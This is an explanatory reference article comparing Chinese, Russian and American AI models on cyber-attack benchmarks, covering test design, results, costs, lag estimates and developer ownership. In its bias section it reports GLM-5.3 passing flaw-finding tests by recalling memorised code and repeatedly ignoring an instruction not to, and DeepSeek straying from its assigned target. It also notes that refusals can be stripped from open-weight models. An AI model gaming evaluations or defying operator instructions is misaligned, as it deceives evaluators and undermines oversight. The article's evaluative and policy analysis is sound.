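# AI models with cyber capabilities in China and Russia: development, safeguards and export controls

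## What is a cyber-capable model, and who builds them in China and Russia?

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can do part of the work of breaking into computer systems or defending them. Most are general-purpose language models trained on text and program code, and the same model can repair a web page for one customer and search a program for security flaws for another. American companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, build the strongest ones. Chinese companies are some months behind and publish many of their models for anyone to download. Russia also has developers, but there is little public information about what their models can do in cyber operations.

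### From a flaw to a takeover

Most break-ins follow a similar course. The attacker starts with a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that can be used in an attack. Many vulnerabilities are publicly known and work only against machines whose owners have not installed the fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker then uses an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the vulnerability to do something the software should not allow, such as running a program of the attacker's choice. This usually gives access to only one machine. To reach a customer database or a control room, the attacker has to move through the network from computer to computer, gaining passwords and permissions along the way.

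Finding flaws is much easier to automate than exploiting them, partly because a machine can check the result. A program that mishandles its memory often crashes, and standard tools can confirm the fault, so a model can make thousands of guesses and keep those the tools confirm. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search at Anthropic. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD.

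An exploit has to do something more precise than crash a program. Operating systems and browsers make this harder with several defences, such as shuffling the layout of memory and confining a web page's code to a sealed-off area. A single flaw often permits just one forbidden act, such as reading a scrap of memory, so an attacker may have to combine three or four to gain control. Anthropic's model found a number of flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. An attacker could trigger many of them remotely, but after several thousand scans the model had not turned any of those into a working remote attack, because Linux's layered defences held. It did write exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

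*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap using ExploitBench, a test built around 41 repaired flaws in the component of Google's Chrome that runs web-page code. The model is given the flaw at the start, so the test does not measure discovery, and it earns credit for 16 capabilities on the way to full control. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. In the standard set-up, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed to run code of its own choice, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws.

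Both skills draw on programming. To find a flaw, a model reads code, works out what the programmer intended, and looks for an input that makes the code do something else. To write an exploit, it has to produce a small, precise program, run it, read the errors and try again. Companies already train their models heavily on programming because customers pay for coding help. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same gains made the model better at repairing flaws.

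That is a developer's account of its own training, and outsiders cannot check it. A similar Chinese claim gives reason for some caution. On its release page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Beijing company Z.ai lists "emergent cyber capability" among the results of expanded post-training, which is training after the first pass over general data, often by rewarding success on practice tasks. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had also let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. General coding skill probably explains much of the ability in both cases, but not all of it in the Chinese one.

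Moving through a network is a different task, which requires dozens of steps in the right order across many machines. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model attempts a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result shows what can happen to a small, poorly defended company once an attacker is inside, but not how a model would fare against a well-defended one.

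### Weights, harnesses and safeguards

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the necessary hardware can download, run and modify it. To run Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used cloud servers with Nvidia's data-centre chips. A closed model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers can use it only through a service.

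For cyber work, a model usually runs as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. The software that gives it tools, splits up the task and checks the results is called the harness. Anthropic searched for flaws with a simple harness that consisted of an isolated copy of the target program, a short instruction, and a second copy of the model to weed out trivial reports. A more elaborate harness can make a large difference to the results. SC Media reported a test by the security company Semgrep on one common type of web flaw. The score combined how many of a model's reports were correct with how many of the flaws it found. In Anthropic's coding harness, no Claude model scored above 37%. In Semgrep's harness, which first pointed the model at the parts of the program worth examining, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 53%. Semgrep warned that this was a single run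 on one set of data, but a gap that large is reason to check which harness was used in any comparison of a Chinese and an American model.

Models are protected against misuse at two levels. Model-level safeguards, mainly refusals, are trained into the weights. The provider runs system-level safeguards around the model, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and user bans. The difference matters most for open-weight models. Someone who downloads the weights is no longer subject to the provider's filters and bans. They can also remove the refusals because, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes, users can modify such models directly.

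CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), but left every model's refusals in place. The American models' scores therefore reflect more capability than an ordinary customer can get from them, while GLM-5.2's score is much closer to what any user with enough chips would get.

### How Mythos Preview became the yardstick

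Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a restricted release instead. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The restricted release was meant to let defenders repair their software before models of similar ability became common, which Cheng and colleagues expected within six to twelve months of May 2026.

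The first evidence of the model's ability came from Anthropic itself. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when given flaws in the Firefox browser that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had found. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also reported thousands of serious zero-days. Outsiders could inspect few of them because fewer than 1% had been fully patched at the time, and the count relied largely on the model's own severity ratings. Human contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them.

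Independent work has since supported the claim about exploits better than the one about discovery. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The research group was unsure about discovery. Companies found far more flaws after April, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, which is heavily audited networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no sign that it was better than the tools the maintainers already had.

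NDTV's *China's New AI Cybersecurity Tool On Par With Anthropic's Mythos* based its claim that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos on the model's ability to detect flaws, the area in which Mythos Preview's lead is least certain. Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that summer that no open-weight model came close to Mythos in generating exploits. GLM-5.3 has since done better. The research firm Irregular called its performance on multi-stage attacks the strongest it had recorded from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

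Mythos has become a point of comparison in China as well. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, called the company's flaw-finding system, Tulongfeng, "China's version of Mythos". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China.

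Mythos Preview is an imperfect yardstick for two reasons. First, Epoch AI points out that some published scores belong to an early version, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one. Second, newer American models have surpassed it, so a Chinese model that equals Mythos Preview today has only reached the American frontier of April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed it on ExploitBench within months, and by October Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access.

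### The developers and their owners

| Developer | Best-known models or products | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), China | GLM | Public company, listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| Moonshot AI, China | Kimi | Private; investors include Alibaba and Tencent |
| DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek V4 | Founder Liang Wenfeng; a state fund holds votes |
| Alibaba, China | Qwen | Public company, listed in New York and Hong Kong |
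| Tencent, China | Hunyuan | Public company, listed in Hong Kong; the largest shareholder is the Dutch investment company Prosus |
| Qihoo 360, China | Tulongfeng (finding flaws), Yitianzhen (defence) | Public company, listed in Shanghai; founder Zhou Hongyi has control |
| Sber, Russia | GigaChat | The Russian state, with 50% plus one share |
| Yandex, Russia | YandexGPT | Russian investors, including managers, since 2024 |
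| Kaspersky, Russia | Security software | Private; founder Eugene Kaspersky is the main owner |
| Positive Technologies, Russia | Security software | Public company, listed in Moscow |
| Solar, Russia | Security services | The state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom |

The list includes several kinds of company. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are dedicated model developers, while Alibaba and Tencent are internet conglomerates that build models and invest in rival developers. Qihoo 360 is a security company, and SC Media describes its Tulongfeng as a system of several agents, so its performance may depend as much on the software around the models as on any one model. The Russian security companies are included because they have the expertise and customers for such tools, but they don't necessarily all train large models.

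This reference calls all of these companies that train their own models sovereign developers, meaning that they do so at home under their own country's law, whether or not the state runs them. Sber is the clearest case of state control among the model builders, while DeepSeek's position is more mixed. Fortune (2026) describes DeepSeek as owned by High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang founded, and DIGITIMES reported in April 2026 that Liang had raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%. The company then took outside money for the first time. Tencent and the battery maker CATL had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up. Liang remains in charge, but according to The Decoder, China's state-backed AI investment fund was the only outside investor allowed to invest directly and keep its votes.

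Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. By April 2025, a group around the founders controlled about 37% of the votes, and the other investors included state bodies and technology companies, as DIGITIMES reported. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports that the company was listed because American officials alleged it was working with China's military. The ownership figures can neither confirm nor refute that allegation.

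Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua professor, founded Moonshot in 2023. Until recently its parent was a holding company in the Cayman Islands, a common arrangement for start-ups that want foreign capital. In November 2026 Moonshot was moving investors' stakes to its main operating business in China ahead of a possible Hong Kong listing, according to Sacra, a site that tracks private companies.

Tests can identify the best Chinese model only among those the testers could obtain, which would leave out any secret government models. ChinaTalk described a hypothetical scenario in which a Chinese equivalent of Mythos stays inside laboratories and ministries while the public hears only rumours. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has published a test of such a model from China or Russia, but that is not evidence that none exists. An intelligence service could also download an open-weight model and retrain it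 on its own machines, leaving outsiders little to observe.

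## How good are Chinese models at finding and exploiting software flaws?

The best Chinese models now find flaws in web applications about as well as the American models tested alongside them, often for a fraction of the price. They are weaker at writing exploits for hardened programs such as browsers, although Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has narrowed that gap, and clearly weaker at carrying out a complete attack across a network. Estimates of how far they lag behind American models range from about four to eight months. These estimates come from very different tests, some with only ten attempts per model, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how each test works.

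### What each test measures

ExploitBench, the test built on 41 repaired Chrome flaws, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, Chrome's engine for web-page code, and the patch that fixed the flaw, which shows where it is. The model then writes code and can submit it to a grading program repeatedly, within a limit that CAISI set at 300 messages per flaw. Under the rules in Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026), the model keeps credit for a capability once any submission has shown it, so it can concentrate on the next one.

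*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) groups the 16 capabilities, or flags, into five tiers, from easiest to hardest. In the lowest tier, the model's code reaches the faulty part of the program, and in the next it triggers the flaw. The two middle tiers cover partial control, such as reading or changing memory that should be off limits. In the top tier, the model takes control of the program's execution and finally runs any code it chooses.

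Testers report ExploitBench results using several measures that are easy to confuse. CAISI reports the share of all flags captured, which was 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also counts the flaws on which a model reached full code execution, about 20 of 41 for the strongest American models in July 2026. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that produced a complete exploit, which was 14% for Mythos Preview. A Chinese model that captured 32% of flags therefore did worse than Mythos Preview, which captured 57%. Comparing the 32% with Anthropic's 14% figure would wrongly make the Chinese model look stronger.

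CyberGym covers an earlier stage. The model reads the code of an open-source program and has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe it as a test of whether a model can identify flaws and confirm that they are real. An analysis by the Italian site Noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, objects that triggering a known flaw is different from finding a vulnerability. It cites the CyberGym paper, in which a search for new flaws produced 759 crashes that people narrowed down to nine confirmed zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes.

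The top models also score too close together on CyberGym for it to rank them. Epoch AI similarly noted that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid a large difference in exploit-writing. In Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 leads Anthropic's Mythos 5 by less than a point on CyberGym but trails it by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench.

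In a capture-the-flag task, the model attacks a small system set up for the purpose to retrieve hidden text that proves it got in. CAISI's collection, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult challenges from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University, scored without partial credit.

UK AISI's narrow tasks resemble these, and cover web attacks, cryptography, analysing finished programs without their source code, and finding and exploiting flaws. The institute grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 it uses for comparisons over time, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word).

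"The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step cyber range, is the only test in this group that requires a long attack. The simulated company network has about 20 machines in four separate zones. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens to follow a route the designers built in. The usual score is the average number of steps completed over ten runs.

### One scale for all the tasks

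CAISI combines results from several cyber tests into a single figure by a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that each model has one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty, and it estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. On the published scale, the relation is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

Chess ratings use the same formula. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves 20% of tasks has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Another 400 points would raise its odds to 2.5, so it would solve about 71% of tasks (2.5/3.5). The same gain would take a model from 50% to 91%, but a model at 90% would only reach 99%. These figures are exact when all the tasks are equally hard, and the change is smaller for a mixed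 set.

The weakness of CAISI's scale is that it assumes each model has a single level of ability. In CAISI's own results, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks (70.5% to 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%). A single scale averages out such differences, so a model's position depends on which tests it took. This matters for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI placed on the scale using ExploitBench alone.

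### Results from late 2025 to August 2026

In late 2025, Chinese models were well behind leading American ones. That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model then available. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, an older capture-the-flag benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi did no better than DeepSeek V3.1, but it did beat DeepSeek's earlier R1, which solved 16.7%.

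DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested it on ten private scenarios, where a perfect score meant the model had found and exploited the flaw unaided. It did worse than Z.ai's GLM-5.1, but the two models approached the scenarios differently and together achieved more than either did alone. An attacker can run as many open-weight models as their budget allows, so tests of single models somewhat understate the capability available to attackers.

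UK AISI also tested V4 Pro and published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on narrow tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading cyber models even when it was released.

GLM-5.2, from June, was the strongest open-weight model CAISI had tested. It captured 21.4% of the flags in ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On CTF-Archive, it solved 39.3% of the challenges, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. Both American models were on public sale, so GLM-5.2 trailed the leading commercially available models as well as the restricted ones.

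Semgrep's flaw-detection test is fair evidence that GLM-5.2 could spot a common web flaw about as well as much more expensive models, but almost no evidence about the skills for which Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. The test was a single run on one type of web flaw, its scores depended heavily on the harness, and it did not require models to write exploits. The headlines that summer gave a different impression. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, relied largely on this test to announce that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos on bug-finding.

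Kimi K3 came out in July, and Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 captured 32% of ExploitBench's flags, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws tested.

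On "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. By then, four publicly released closed models had also finished the range, and the best two did so in six and seven of their ten runs.

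Two weeks before the 24% result for GLM-5.2, CAISI had put the model at 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a stated error of less than one point. Small differences in set-up can evidently move a score by two or three points, so a lead of that size between two models means little. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger, and K3 also leads on the range.

GLM-5.3, released in August, was the first Chinese model to write complete browser exploits with any regularity. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far in an assessment published on 17 September. Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, also ran its own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts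 on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also used a private benchmark of 100 tasks in which the model has to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%, while Kimi K3 and the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none.

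Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. Kumari reports that in one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working browser exploit for $20.40, using eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic chose which cases to report and did not say how many sessions failed, so the cases show what the models can do with a skilled person involved, but not how often they succeed.

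GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover from failures. It completed three at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate assessments, leading closed models finished nine of ten and 12 of 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The Straits Times identifies the model that finished nine of ten as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and notes that the tests were not identical.

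### Newer models, web flaws and cost

In the autumn, security companies ran a different kind of test, mostly on websites and small company networks, and Chinese models did much better on these tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored zero on Anthropic's control test, stood out.

The security company Enclave tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 11 vulnerable targets and four repaired ones. Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, reports that the model ran code on all 11 vulnerable targets but failed against the repaired ones, and that the successful runs cost $4.65 in total. Enclave then reviewed every command and found that only six of the 11 attacks had followed the planned route. The other five had used openings that the testers did not know they had left. Unplanned routes are just as useful to an attacker, but they make the result harder to interpret because they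 may have been easier than the routes the test was meant to measure.

BB Arena, an independent benchmark, uses 100 private web tasks and counts one as solved only when the model proves four successive stages of the attack. In late November, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 22 tasks solved. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max nine. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 12, though it is well ahead of any Chinese model on the kind of work ExploitBench tests.

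The Israeli company A Security got a similar result with purpose-built web applications, each containing 14 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. With 14 flaws, 93% is 13 and 86% is 12, so DeepSeek led by one flaw. The models also worked from a list of 100 leads inside A Security's own four-agent system, which did part of the work for them.

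Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested models on longer attacks in a study that WIRED reported on in November. In one scenario, the model had to enter a company network through a public website. In the other, it had to break into one company and use that access to reach a second. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81% of the goals overall and a DeepSeek model 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. In some parts of the study, DeepSeek's model was level or slightly ahead.

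How well Chinese models perform depends on the kind of flaw. A web attack often involves trying many plausible things quickly and noticing which one worked, and a cheap, persistent model can do that well. Taking control of a browser requires a precise program that gets past several layers of defence, and most Chinese models still fail at it. This is an interpretation of the scores, but it would explain how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within one task of the leader on BB Arena but scored zero on Anthropic's test.

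Price is the clearest Chinese advantage:

| Source | What the price covers | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | One range run of 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5 and 4.6: about $85 |
| UK AISI | One task that both models always solved | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| UK AISI | One task that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |
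| Mediafax, on Vals | One attempt at a simulated network | DeepSeek: $2–3 | GPT-6 Sol: $17–46 |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on A Security | One confirmed flaw | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: $0.81; GLM-5.3: $10.49 | Closed models: $9.54–31.85 |

Costs can be compared fairly only on work that both models completed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's $1.19 range run stopped early. UK AISI calculated its figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. A Security left out the cost of finding the leads. But DeepSeek was 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on tasks that both always solved, a gap too large for any plausible correction to remove. GLM's cost advantage is much smaller. Axios put GLM-5.2's running costs at roughly half those of its American rivals, and GLM-5.3 cost slightly more per confirmed flaw than Gemini did.

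One run of ExploitBench with Mythos Preview cost $36,428, about 12 times as much as with GPT-5.5, according to gentic.news. Such costs are one reason testers make few attempts.

### How much can such small samples show?

Anthropic's figures of 50 exploits for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, each in 410 attempts, are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If every attempt were independent, the 95% range for the true difference would run from a lead of about six points for Mythos Preview to a lead of about three points for GLM-5.3. The attempts are probably not independent, though. The total of 410 suggests ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. If each model exploited a given flaw either every time or never, there would be only 41 independent results per model, and the range would be about three times as wide.

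The test therefore does not show which of the two models is better, or that they are equal. It does show that GLM-5.3 writes complete exploits fairly often. Kimi K3 produced none on the 41 flaws it was tested on. A model with GLM-5.3's success rate, making one attempt at each flaw, would produce about five on average, and the chance of it producing none is below 1%. GLM-5.3 is therefore probably better than K3 at writing exploits, unless Anthropic's set-up was much more favourable to the model than the one the two governments used. K3's true success rate could still be above zero, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time would fail all 41 attempts about one time in 20.

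Anthropic's private benchmark supports weaker conclusions. Its scores of 4% and 6% represent only four and six completed tasks, and even the gap between GLM-5.3's four and its Chinese rivals' zero could be due to chance.

Kimi K3 solved the cyber range "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 0.3% to 45%, so it is unlikely to solve the range reliably, but its rate is otherwise very uncertain. Mythos Preview solved the range in three of ten runs. These results do not prove a difference between the two models, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would solve the range once or not at all in about 15% of such tests. The best American model solved it in seven of ten runs, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap between that result and Kimi K3's.

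A single solve proves that a model can finish the range. Ten failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that finishes one run in ten would still fail all ten about 35% of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of solves because every run counts toward it, and on that measure the order of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the leading American models is clear.

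Irregular's result of three out of 13 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 54%. The gap between that and the closed models' nine out of ten is too wide to be explained by chance alone, but some of it could arise because the closed models faced a different set of scenarios.

### Four months behind, or eight?

A Chinese model's capability lag is the number of months between its release and that of the earlier frontier model that performs about as well. GLM-5.2's lag varies with what is tested. On UK AISI's narrow tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it matched Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. CAISI also found its cyber ability level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. It put GLM-5.2's general ability, which also covers mathematics, science and ordinary programming, level with GPT-5.2 from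 December 2025, a lag of six months.

The Straits Times reports that the American estimate of GLM-5.3's lag is again about four months. Anthropic's exploit results are consistent with this, since Mythos Preview was announced in April and GLM-5.3 came out in August. Irregular's work on long attacks suggests a lag of about eight months. According to Pogorelec, the firm saw a progression in GLM-5.3 that it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is eight months older than GLM-5.3. This comparison is looser than one based on matching scores, but it fits UK AISI's finding that Chinese models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

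The token limit also affects the measured lag. On the range, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. If testers had stopped the runs there, they would have seen no lag between the two. The limit seems to make little difference on short tasks. When UK AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the results still matched those of the same American models. The institute could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the range because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

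The estimated lag between American and Chinese models also depends on which event is measured. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations, after Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones", one of these simulations, in July. Measured by first solves, the lag is three months, but K3 was still far less consistent than the leading American models.

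The evidence suggests that Chinese models lag American ones by about four months on short tasks and exploit-writing, and by seven or eight months on long attacks. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. However, its July comparison matched Chinese models with American ones from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. UK AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would reproduce those jumps. GLM-5.3 has since come close to doing so on exploits, but not on long attacks.

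Because the leading models are improving so fast, a short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, yet Mythos Preview, then two months old, captured more than twice as many of ExploitBench's flags.

UK AISI's newest results, published on 1 December 2026, come from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated research company with a hardened network and no deliberately planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the company's research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. Both models carried out original security research and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

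The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy every time, even though it had already overtaken Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A model that has only drawn level with Mythos Preview, as GLM-5.3 roughly has, would therefore probably fail too. If the lag stays between four and eight months, an open-weight model as capable as the two Astra models would appear by about August 2027. That assumes Chinese developers can match another jump in capability on the usual schedule, but they have not yet matched the last one on long attacks.

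Zero Energy was also easier than UK AISI had intended. Help Net Security lists the reasons. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. One of Windows' stronger password protections was off because it did not work well with the simulation. The software had no updates from September 2026 or later. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm.

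### What could bias these results

These ranges have no human defenders, which makes both American and Chinese models look more capable than they would against a defended network. This may not affect the comparison much unless one model is easier to detect than another, which "The Last Ones" does not measure. A Security did include some automatic defences, such as web traffic filters and request limits. It also found that DeepSeek strayed from its assigned lead at least 4.5% of the time, about twice as often as the others, which would be a problem for a company testing its own systems but hardly for an attacker.

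Memory is a more serious problem for tests of flaw-finding. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and then reviewed the transcripts. Pogorelec reports that the model had drawn on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. It could compare the altered program with the original it remembered, which is much easier than understanding why the code is unsafe. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the knowledge is already in the model's weights. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did.

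Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so this is not a reason to discount only Chinese scores. Tests are more trustworthy when models cannot have seen the answers. BB Arena keeps its tasks private and A Security built new applications for its test, so DeepSeek's good results on both cannot come from remembered answers. Memory is also unlikely to explain the previously unknown browser flaws that Anthropic found with GLM-5.3.

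Most testers put little effort into getting the best out of Chinese models. UK AISI did no special tuning and thinks that it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because of this. Scores can also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.5 of ExploitBench's 16 flags in one set-up and 4.3 in another, according to gentic.news, while CAISI's score of 40.7%, with a feature called AutoNudge switched on, is equivalent to 6.5 flags. Models often stop before they have run out of ideas, and *Stopping Is Not the Limit* compares agents that stop when they choose with agents that have to carry on from a summary of their work. A determined attacker would make a model carry on and could also retrain an open-weight one, but none of these tests tried retraining. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, but it believed that Z.ai serves the same version to customers, and it reproduced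 some of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not reduced performance.

Several of the organisations doing the testing have an interest in the results. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. When it published the first, on DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed American AI dominating, and CAISI's announcement included his warning against relying on foreign AI. Anthropic competes with Z.ai for customers and has argued publicly for tighter rules. Enclave, Semgrep and A Security sell security products and benefit from attention.

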